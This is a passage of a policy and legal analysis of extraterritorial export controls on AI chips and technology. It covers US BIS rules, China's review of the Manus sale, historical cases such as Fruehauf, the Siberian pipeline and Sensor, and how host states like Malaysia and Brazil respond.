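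Chinese state media have tried to limit the alarm. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* presents the case as unusual, not as a general ban on AI companies going abroad. The government has reason to want founders to believe this. If technology developed in China remains subject to Chinese control after its developers leave, founders can avoid that control by starting their companies in Singapore or California. China would then keep its hold on existing companies but lose some future ones.

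## What entitles a state to regulate abroad, and who can contest it?

China could get the Manus sale undone because the founders were in Beijing, and BIS can pressure a data center in Johor because the operator needs American chips. This leverage doesn't establish that either government had a right to make its rule, because international law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers with different limits.

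### Making a rule and enforcing it

Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, and a state can sometimes use it over people abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make people obey, for example by arresting them or seizing their goods. A state may use it on another state's territory only with that state's consent. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to commit murder in Brazil, but French police can't arrest the suspect there without Brazil's consent.

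In 1927, an international court ruled on a case in which a French steamer, the *Lotus*, had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people. Turkey had prosecuted the French officer on watch after the *Lotus* reached Istanbul. The court said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it, but that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. It found no rule against this prosecution, because the offense had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. Many lawyers now expect a state to show more than the absence of a prohibition. According to Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, a state needs a genuine connection to the people, property or conduct it regulates.

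BIS mostly respects the limit on enforcement abroad. Its officials inspect foreign sites with permission, and it punishes foreign companies by fining them or refusing them American goods. A refusal takes place in the United States but is meant to change what someone does in another country, such as Malaysia. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020) argue in *Secondary Sanctions* that penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party may break international law, depending on the penalties' nature and effects. The usual defense of such penalties is that no state has to trade with everyone.

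### Four grounds for a rule

Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, including acts that begin abroad and end within its territory. Under the nationality principle, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) determined a company's nationality mainly by its place of incorporation and registered office.

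The other two grounds cover foreigners who act abroad. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on its territory. American courts developed the doctrine in antitrust cases, such as those against foreign cartels that raised prices in the United States, and it remains controversial. Under the protective principle, a state may regulate conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests. The standard examples are spying and counterfeiting its currency. States generally accept this principle but have not agreed on which interests it protects.

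The table applies the four grounds to the main American and Chinese rules. The first two rows concern a distributor in Singapore that sells chips made in Taiwan.

| Rule | Territory | Nationality | Effects | Protection of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | No | No | Doubtful, because any harm depends on what the buyer does later | The main ground |
| Headquarters test | No | No, because neither seller nor buyer is American | Doubtful, for the same reason | The main ground |
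| U.S.-person controls | Yes, for anyone in the United States | Yes, for citizens and American companies | Not needed | Not needed |
| China's security review of the Manus sale | Yes, if Meta gained control of a business still in China | Yes for the Chinese founders, but not for Meta or the Singapore company | Doubtful | Possible, if losing the technology threatened security |

The U.S.-person controls fit most easily with jurisdiction based on nationality. BIS excludes foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a U.S. person, which avoids the argument over whether an American parent makes a company American. Green card holders who live abroad fit slightly less well, since they are not U.S. nationals.

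The headquarters test helps BIS decide which buyers are a risk, but it doesn't give the United States jurisdiction based on nationality, because the companies it identifies are Chinese. When Nvidia ships a chip from California, territory is a sufficient basis for regulating the shipment. But when a Singapore distributor sells a chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the only American connection may be the technology used to make it.

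The contested connection is an item's origin in the regulating state. BIS claims authority over American items "wherever located", and the foreign direct product rule extends a similar claim to things made with American technology. But no accepted principle gives a state jurisdiction over people merely because they handle something that came from it. Voetelink rejects the idea that an object can have a nationality and looks to the protective principle instead.

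China's case on Manus has a similar weakness. If officials relied on the fact that engineers first built the product in Beijing, they were treating software as permanently Chinese, much as BIS treats a server as permanently American. China has also begun to regulate foreigners based on the origin of goods. Bloomberg Law's *China Sets Precedent by Banning Others From Selling Goods to US* (2024) reports that in December 2024 China banned sales of materials such as gallium to the United States and applied the ban to sellers outside China. Yang and Tong's *An Introduction to International Trade* describes Chinese rules that can also cover foreign-made items. Customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful, so each government weakens its objection to the other's rules by writing similar ones.

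### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

Long before AI chips existed, courts faced the question of whether a state can regulate its companies' foreign subsidiaries. In the 1960s, the United States embargo on China under the Trading with the Enemy Act also applied to foreign companies that Americans controlled, including the Canadian companies Corcoran discusses in *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*.

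American shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers. The French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from it to export to China. The US Treasury directed the American parent to stop the deal, and the parent's international division told Fruehauf-France to cancel. Berliet refused to accept the cancellation and threatened to sue.

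The president of Fruehauf-France, Raoul Massardy, resigned and went to court with the other French directors. Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, reports that Berliet accounted for 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports, that canceling could cost more than five million francs in damages, and that more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The American directors replied that a court should not manage a company on behalf of its minority shareholders.

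The commercial court put a temporary administrator in charge of the company to carry out the contract, and in May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision. It reasoned that judges should put the interests of the company above the personal interests of particular shareholders, even a majority. Canceling the order would have ruined the company's finances and reputation. Because the court decided the case under French company law, it did not need to rule on whether the American embargo broke international law.

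The ruling also meant that the Treasury did not hold the American parent responsible for the delivery, because the parent no longer controlled Fruehauf-France. A similar case could arise under the Treasury's current investment rules. If a French court took the decision about a barred investment away from an American parent, the parent could argue that it had no reasonable step left to take.

### The Siberian pipeline

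In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned exports of American equipment for a 3,500-mile pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The ban stopped shipments of General Electric rotors, which European companies needed for the pipeline's turbines. But some rotors had already arrived, and a French company had a license to make more.

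On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, even for goods with no American content. The extension also covered foreign companies that made equipment with licensed American technology, regardless of when they had received it, and applied to contracts they had already signed. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) cites a Commerce Department estimate that the extension affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

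France formally ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries, to finish its compressors for the pipeline. On August 26 workers loaded them onto a ship under police supervision. That afternoon the Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from all American exports. It issued similar orders against other European suppliers, then narrowed all the orders to cover only oil and gas equipment. The commerce secretary estimated that the orders would cost four of the companies $75 million to $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and would cost American companies about $600 million.

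The European governments had already protested. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) went through the possible grounds and rejected each one:

- Territory: the companies were acting in Europe.
- Nationality: a company incorporated in Europe was European, whoever owned it. As for licensees, "Goods and technology do not have any nationality."
- Protection of security: the United States had issued the order under the foreign policy section of its export law, not the national security section.
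- Effects: a European sale to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect in the United States.

They also pointed out that American law restricted American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. Yet the United States was now asking European companies to join a boycott that served American foreign policy.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, and announced an agreement with the allies to tighten credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later France said it was "not a party" to the agreement. France held that the sanctions were illegal and that the United States should drop them without getting anything in return, and neither side changed its legal position.

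### The judge in The Hague

While the governments argued, a Dutch court ruled on the same order. Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, a French company, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor Nederland for use in the Soviet Union. Geophones detect ground vibrations and are used to look for oil. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, told the buyer that the June order prevented it from delivering.

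On September 17, 1982, the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch judge could take account of another country's mandatory rules if they were closely enough connected to the case. The judge therefore had to decide whether the United States had been entitled to make its rule. The summary in a published report of the case, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists nationality, protection and effects among the grounds at issue.

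None of these grounds for jurisdiction helped Sensor. It was a Dutch company because it had been formed under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States recognized companies' nationality on that basis. The embargo served American foreign policy, which was not enough to satisfy the protective principle. The judge also could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct effects in the United States.

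*Sensor* is the more useful precedent for someone challenging an export control, because the judge applied international law. But a single trial judge decided it in urgent proceedings, and the goods were not American. Neither case settled whether a state may keep control over its technology after export, and the foreign direct product rule depends on that power.

### Can buyers agree to American jurisdiction?

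The United States replies that foreign buyers know the conditions when they buy. Before 1982, American exporters of sensitive technology often had to obtain the foreign recipient's written assurance that it would not send the technology, or certain products made with it, to listed countries. On this view, the United States was holding a French licensee to its own promise rather than imposing American law on it.

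The June 1982 order did not fit this account well, because it also covered companies that had received the technology without making any such promise. When Dresser sued, the government argued that an export continued for as long as a foreign company had a license to use the technology, so new limits could apply at any time. Perlow finds this unconvincing, because under the government's own regulations an export happened when someone sent or revealed the information.

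The Europeans objected more broadly that a private contract cannot give a government regulatory power that international law denies it, and that a company cannot sign away its own state's right to object. This seems correct. A Malaysian operator's signature may be a good reason to hold the operator to its contract, but Malaysia is not a party to that contract.

Consent is a better argument for the validated end user program, which operators apply to join, than for the remote-access rule of November 2026. That rule is more like the pipeline order because it also restricts chips that operators bought before the rule existed.

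### Is national security enough?

BIS now cites national security for each new version of the foreign direct product rule. Voetelink suspects that officials learned to do this from the events of 1982. He concludes that the protective principle can justify the rules in general, including the ones on AI chips, but he calls it a big step from espionage and counterfeiting to the development of chips and AI. His argument for extending the principle that far depends partly on China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. He also advises the United States to explain much more clearly how each rule protects its security.

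*Out of Control*, Teter's 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, is far more critical. Teter mainly criticizes the rules for companies on the Entity List, which can cover almost any product made with listed American technology. These rules could stop a French company from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker if one of the vacuum cleaner's chips was made with a machine that triggers the rules. Teter argues that if such products were dangerous, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would have put them on its control list.

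Teter's other evidence is the Affiliates Rule, which the United States suspended when China agreed to pause its restrictions on rare earths. To Teter, this suggests that officials saw the rule as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute rather than as necessary for American security. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because governments also trade away real security measures, as they do in arms control treaties.

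These criticisms apply much less to the AI chip rule. It names particular products, and Teter accepts that international law would probably defer to a state that identifies specific items as dangerous, even if the state restricts them for many buyers. The rule therefore has a reasonable claim to the protective principle, though the claim is weaker for a chip that BIS would let the same buyer have in exchange for a trade concession.

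### The World Trade Organization

Export controls can also conflict with trade treaties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members from restricting exports, but Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. AI chips could fall under military supplies, although most buyers are civilians.

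The United States says that each country judges its own security interests and that the World Trade Organization (WTO) should not review them. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It said that members have wide discretion but must use it in good faith and may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. In December 2022, other panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminum.

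The United States appealed, but the appeals cannot be heard because the WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020, after the United States blocked appointments for years. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that challenged the AI chip controls could win before a panel and get only a public finding in its favor.

The ICJ is no easier to use. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua, so another state could challenge US export controls there only if the United States agreed to the case.

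### American courts

A foreign government generally cannot sue the United States in American courts without U.S. consent, and American law bars private parties from suing under the WTO agreements. Companies can still argue that BIS has gone beyond what Congress allowed. The Export Control Reform Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter reads this as leaving that jurisdiction unchanged, which would mean BIS cannot extend it by regulation. American judges also follow a principle from 1804 that a statute should not be read to violate international law if another reading is possible. Under the act, controls that the United States imposes alone should be limited to specific security and foreign policy interests.

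Judges have been unreceptive to such arguments. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies, so a company normally has to show that BIS plainly violated a clear limit on its power. In 2022, a federal appeals court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" in FedEx's suit over its duty to screen packages. The same year, the court read the act broadly and refused to suspend the Entity List restrictions on a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labor.

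Teter expects few companies to sue and fewer to win. A company that BIS has fined can ask a court to review the penalty, but by then it may prefer to settle, as Seagate did for $300 million. Most companies in this business also need BIS to approve their next license. During the pipeline dispute, Dresser, Creusot-Loire and John Brown brought cases in the United States, but diplomats resolved the dispute before the cases concluded.

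### Courts in the host state

Both clear victories over American orders came in the courts of the country where the subsidiary was. These courts can enforce their decisions because the company, its managers and its goods are within their reach. They can also apply ordinary contract and company law, so a judge may never have to decide what the protective principle means.

If a data center in the Netherlands stopped serving a Chinese customer because of the remote-access rule, the customer could sue there and cite *Sensor*. The customer would have a harder case than the plaintiff did in 1982, because BIS relies on national security this time, the chips are of American origin while the geophones were not, and the contract may well let the operator stop service when export rules change.

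Winning in court might not help the customer much either. Sensor could make its own geophones, and Fruehauf-France its own trailers, but the data center needs chips that BIS must license. A Dutch judge could order the data center to keep its existing machines running for the customer, but could not make BIS license the next delivery.

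## When do host states resist, and with what results?

Dutch and French courts once ordered companies to defy American embargoes, but no host government appears to have gone that far over AI chips. Most have complied and negotiated. The table lists the ways governments have responded to other countries' trade controls, with an example of each.

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed office in 2026 as part of an FBI inquiry | They found server racks without chips |
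| Parallel national controls | In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country | BIS still classed Malaysia as a diversion risk in 2026 |
| Bargaining for an exemption | Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own chipmaking equipment in 2023 | BIS exempted them from several American rules |
| Legal blocking | In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran | Many large companies left Iran anyway |
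| Retaliation | In October 2025 China announced worldwide controls on rare earths | China and the United States each suspended a rule |
| Replacing the supplier | In May 2025 a Malaysian official announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips | The government disowned the project within days |

### Five countries on a list

BIS announced its rule on rented computing on November 16, 2026, just as President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

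Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. A country whose officials fail to stop a chip dealer could therefore lose sales of unrelated goods.

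Two Singapore ministries responded within a day, saying they were asking American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They added that the government does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely, because it did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports both responses, as well as the earlier Indonesian raid, where the chips were missing, suggesting that nobody had ever installed them there.

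Brazil had more reason to complain. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely reason for the restrictions is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a large data center. The Brazilian government may now need American permission for a state supercomputer project worth about 1 billion reais. American-owned data centers in Brazil are exempt if they send BIS monthly reports on the chips they buy.

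Even so, the Brazilian government first responded by studying the effects (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026), and it does not appear to have taken any countermeasure over chips. It did contest American tariff increases, asking the World Trade Organization in November to investigate them and planning to ask again in December after the United States blocked the first request (Galão, *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, 2026).

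A possible reason for the difference is that Brazil has no other source of the chips. The economist Igor Lucena, interviewed by Galão (2026) in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, says that Brazil cannot make the most advanced chips and could hardly import them from other markets. He thinks the restriction may be among the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil.

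### Malaysia complies and objects

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five, or at least has said the most about it. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Two days after the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers should comply with the American rules and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of them. He also wanted BIS to clarify how licensing would work and what services operators could still provide to others, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

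The Malaysian government then, in effect, applied a US blacklist on its own territory. It told the 117 projects not to host, lease computing to or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliated companies, which BIS had blacklisted in November, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar described the American condition as a requirement that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. BIS, however, describes a license requirement for advanced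 chips going into Malaysia. Anwar may have been referring to a demand in the wider trade talks, or may have confused the two requirements.

This makes Anwar's objection less direct than it sounds. A Chinese company can build a chip factory in Malaysia without breaking the November rule, and he did not promise to protect a data center that rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese lab without a license.

On December 6 Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers. Malaysia was still negotiating with the United States, had begun discussing a joint approach with Singapore, and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to adopt a common position, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Four of the five listed countries belong to ASEAN, so a shared position could make it harder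 for the United States to offer one of them better terms than its neighbors.

### Malaysia's permits and its trade agreement

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of American origin or ships them through the country. The government relied on a clause in its Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on its control list. The clause requires companies to notify officials at least 30 days before shipping such goods if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse them.

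The permit rule covers chips leaving Malaysia. It does not restrict who may use them inside the country, so a Chinese lab could still rent them in Johor. It also did not give officials a list of the companies that had brought chips in, and the lack of one became a problem for them in 2026.

In October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed a trade agreement. One clause requires Malaysia to align itself with export controls that the United States adopts without other countries, and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them by supplying what American companies may not. If the clause took effect, Malaysia would have a treaty duty to support rules that the US Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite at any time. But both governments first had to complete their domestic procedures, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that had led Malaysia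 to negotiate. The agreement's future has been in doubt since then.

Malaysia's permits did not keep it off the November list. They might have helped more if officials had used them in a prominent prosecution, but a government considering similar controls now has less reason to expect a reward for adopting them.

### How Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions

Japan and the Netherlands did better because they make machines that the United States wanted to keep from Chinese chip factories. American companies had been losing sales since October 2022, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still sell many of their products. In early 2023 the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to introduce controls. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list that July, and the Dutch began requiring licenses for some advanced lithography machines in September.

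BIS accommodated these controls in its own rules. In October 2023, for example, it exempted many Americans working at Japanese and Dutch companies. At the same time, it removed the de minimis exemption for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the country the machine came from had put it on its own control list. The Dutch government added two older ASML models to its list in September 2024. After that, ASML applied to the Dutch government for those licenses instead of to the US government.

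In December 2024 BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan, from its new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking equipment. The exemption was not always a reward for new controls, because the list also includes countries such as Iceland with no such industry to regulate.

In return for these exemptions, the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to much of what the United States wanted. They kept the power to decide individual cases, which matters if they later disagree with BIS about a customer. The controls also hurt ASML less than many had feared, at least at first. Its Chinese sales rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 as customers bought older machines that the controls did not cover and rushed to get others delivered before the deadlines.

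### Protests against the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 favored 18 partner countries, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. Data centers in Poland faced a national limit on growth that those in neighboring Germany did not, although both countries belong to NATO and the EU's single market.

The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the rule. Two senior members said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Poland also protested, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, sought better treatment.

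When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Protests from host states may therefore have had some effect, but American companies had also campaigned against the rule, and in April seven Republican senators had asked the commerce secretary to withdraw it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the senators argued that it would burden American companies and push buyers toward cheap Chinese substitutes. The new administration also had its own reasons to discard its predecessor's policy. It is therefore hard to know what the host states' protests would have achieved alone.

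### The EU blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Council Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, after Congress passed laws that penalized foreign companies for some dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute has four main parts:

- EU companies may not comply with the listed foreign laws, unless the European Commission gives them permission because obeying the ban would cause serious harm.
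- They must tell the Commission within 30 days if one of those laws affects their interests.
- Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.
- Companies can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them.

At first the EU's blocking statute worked as a bargaining tool. The EU also brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and by 1998 the two sides had reached an understanding under which the United States held back parts of its sanctions and the EU let its case lapse.

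The EU's blocking statute worked much less well in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The EU extended the statute to cover them, but the French oil company Total still left a gas project in Iran worth almost $5 billion. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, so obeying the EU could have cost the company far more than the project was worth, and European governments could not offer it another dollar-based financial system.

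Companies can also find lawful reasons to end business relationships. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary had ended its telephone contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The court said that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying an American law listed in the EU's blocking statute, it must prove that it had another motive.

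The EU's blocking statute does not cover the EAR's chip controls because it applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which deal with Cuba and Iran. A Dutch data center can therefore refuse a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules without breaking the statute. The Commission could propose adding the chip controls to the annex, but then the data center would have to choose between breaking EU law and losing access to American chips. The EU wants more of those chips, so it has little reason to put its own companies in that position.

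### China's blocking rules

China's commerce ministry issued its own blocking rules in January 2021, covering foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. A Chinese company must report such a restriction within 30 days. The ministry can then order people not to comply with the foreign law, and a company that suffers losses because someone complied anyway can sue that person in a Chinese court.

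The November 2026 rule on rented computing fits this description fairly well, since it can stop a Chinese lab from dealing with a Malaysian data center. But it is the Malaysian operator that has to obey BIS, and it may have no property or staff in China. It would have to worry about an order from Beijing as well only if it did other business in China.

China has added to these rules several times. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them, and the State Council issued detailed provisions under it in March 2025. In April 2026 the State Council adopted a broader regulation against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The following month the ministry issued its first order under the 2021 rules, prohibiting compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries.

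In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American law. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the American measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could therefore face a legal risk whether it used the chips or refused them because of the American warning.

### How China copied the American method

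On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on rare earths that closely resembled the American system. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply.

| American rule | China's October 2025 version |
|---|---|
| De minimis rule, usually with a limit of 25 percent | A license for certain foreign-made goods if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of their value |
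| Foreign direct product rule | A license for certain goods that foreigners make with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| 50 percent rule for affiliates | A general policy of refusing licenses to listed companies and to those at least half owned by them |
| Restrictions on U.S. persons | Permission for Chinese citizens and companies to help with foreign rare-earth mining and processing |

The most striking difference was the share of controlled content that triggered each rule. A Japanese company selling a $2 million machine to South Korea would need Beijing's permission if the machine contained $2,000 worth of listed Chinese material (0.1% of its value). Under the usual US de minimis rule, the same machine could contain almost $500,000 worth of controlled American parts (just under 25%) without needing Washington's permission.

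China also said it would review applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. The rules could therefore have affected chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American designers.

President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He met Xi on October 30, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same one-year period. The part of China's rules covering foreign-made goods was due to start on December 1, 2025, so China never applied it. China's April 2025 license requirements for seven rare earths stayed in force.

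BIS has since extended its suspension to January 10, 2027. China has probably kept to the agreement too, although the American extension does not prove that. Neither government has given up its rule, and each can use the end of a suspension to pressure the other.

China's retaliation won the suspension of an American export rule in direct exchange for something the United States wanted, which smaller states had not achieved through years of protests. But China was acting as the home state of the restricted companies, and few host states control anything comparable to rare earths.

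A host can also suffer retaliation for acting against a Chinese company. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It cited bad management and the risk of losing European technology, though American officials had earlier pressed for changes at the company because its owner was on the Entity List. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

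### Replacing American technology

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would build a national AI system on 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. BIS had issued its warning about those chips days earlier. Teo's office soon withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry said the government had not developed or endorsed the project. The planned system would have been small compared with the data centers already under construction in Johor.

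In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as military goods, which made it nearly impossible to launch one containing American parts on a Chinese rocket. The European company that became Thales Alenia Space responded by building satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, and China launched several. American satellite companies complained that they were losing business, and in 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back under the looser civilian rules.

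That replacement was incomplete, because an American supplier had wrongly classified some of its components. The satellites still contained controlled American parts, and the French-Italian manufacturer stopped selling the line. AI chips would be harder to replace, because a chip with no American parts can still fall under the foreign direct product rule.

### Who resists China's reach?

Singapore's government does not appear to have publicly protested China's order that Meta and Manus undo their deal, even though Manus was based in Singapore. It also had little cooperation to withhold, because the founders were in China and China did not need Singapore's courts or police to enforce the order. Singapore said in response to the American chip rule that it does not condone using the country to get around other countries' laws, and that position seems to apply to Chinese law as well.

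In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had told more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians to leave its Indian factories. Chinese officials had reportedly encouraged companies to limit transfers of technology and skilled staff to India. India could not make the engineers stay, and Foxconn brought in people from Taiwan and elsewhere.

The rare-earth rules met much stronger resistance because they imposed requirements on companies in many countries at once. The EU and Japan objected, and the United States could threaten tariffs. Hosts seem to resist China less when it recalls its own people than when it restricts what foreign companies may sell to each other. When China recalls an engineer or founder, the host government also has no obvious point at which to refuse.

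### Why enforcement needs the host

BIS cannot search a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks an inspection for 60 days, BIS puts the company it wanted to inspect on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. The threat to the company gives the government a reason to let inspectors in. In December 2022, BIS took about 25 Chinese organizations off the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry had allowed inspections.

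Governments also hold different parts of the evidence. When a factory in Taiwan ships servers directly to Malaysia, the goods never pass through American customs, so the importer's name is in Taiwanese and Malaysian records. Yet CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials were struggling to enforce the rules without proper information on customers. Johari told parliament that Malaysia had therefore asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to The News International.

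BIS should soon have better information, because sellers must now apply for licenses or report sales to American-owned companies. That will help with future shipments, but Malaysia also has to trace chips that arrived earlier. In November a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would review past shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Johari had said the previous day that Malaysia had received no evidence of violations, adding, "We cannot simply accuse", AsiaOne reported.

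Breaking an American rule is also not automatically a crime in the host state, which limits what prosecutors there can charge. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Ministers explained that Singapore is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. If the men had told the suppliers the truth, the same sale might not have been a crime in Singapore.

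### Comparing the cases

Whether a host government resists might depend on what it gains by cooperating, whether it has another supplier, and whether its own companies bear the cost. The table applies these three conditions to the main cases, including the 1982 pipeline dispute and the UAE's chip deal. For China, the second condition is instead whether it had leverage of its own.

| Case | Gain from cooperating | Another supplier, or leverage of its own | Cost to its own companies | Response |
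|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1982 | Little | Largely, through its own factories | High | Defied the order |
| EU, 2018 | Little | No substitute for dollar finance | High | Blocked in law, but companies complied |
| Japan and the Netherlands, 2023 | Exemptions and shared security aims | Yes, they made the equipment | Moderate | Adopted their own controls |
| EU countries outside the partner group, 2025 | Little | No | Moderate | Protested |
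| UAE, 2025 | Large chip supplies | Weak | Some | Accepted conditions |
| China, 2025 | Little | Yes, rare earths | High | Retaliated |
| Malaysia, 2025–26 | Investment and chips | Weak | High | Complied and bargained |
| Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, 2026 | Continued access to chips | Weak | Uncertain | Cooperated or reviewed the rule |
| Brazil, 2026 | Little beyond access | Weak | Uncertain | Reviewed the rule |

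Potential losses to local companies explain why governments complain, but not which ones defy an order, since companies in nearly all these places had something to lose. The November rule puts much of the burden on local operators. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Reuters that data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia would have to know what their customers were running (also quoted in Galão). The three governments still did not tell operators to ignore the rule.

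The benefits of cooperating with the United States explain fairly well why Japan, the Netherlands and the UAE did so. They explain Brazil's response less well, because Brazil got no new benefit and still took no visible action over chips, even though it had a broader dispute with the United States.

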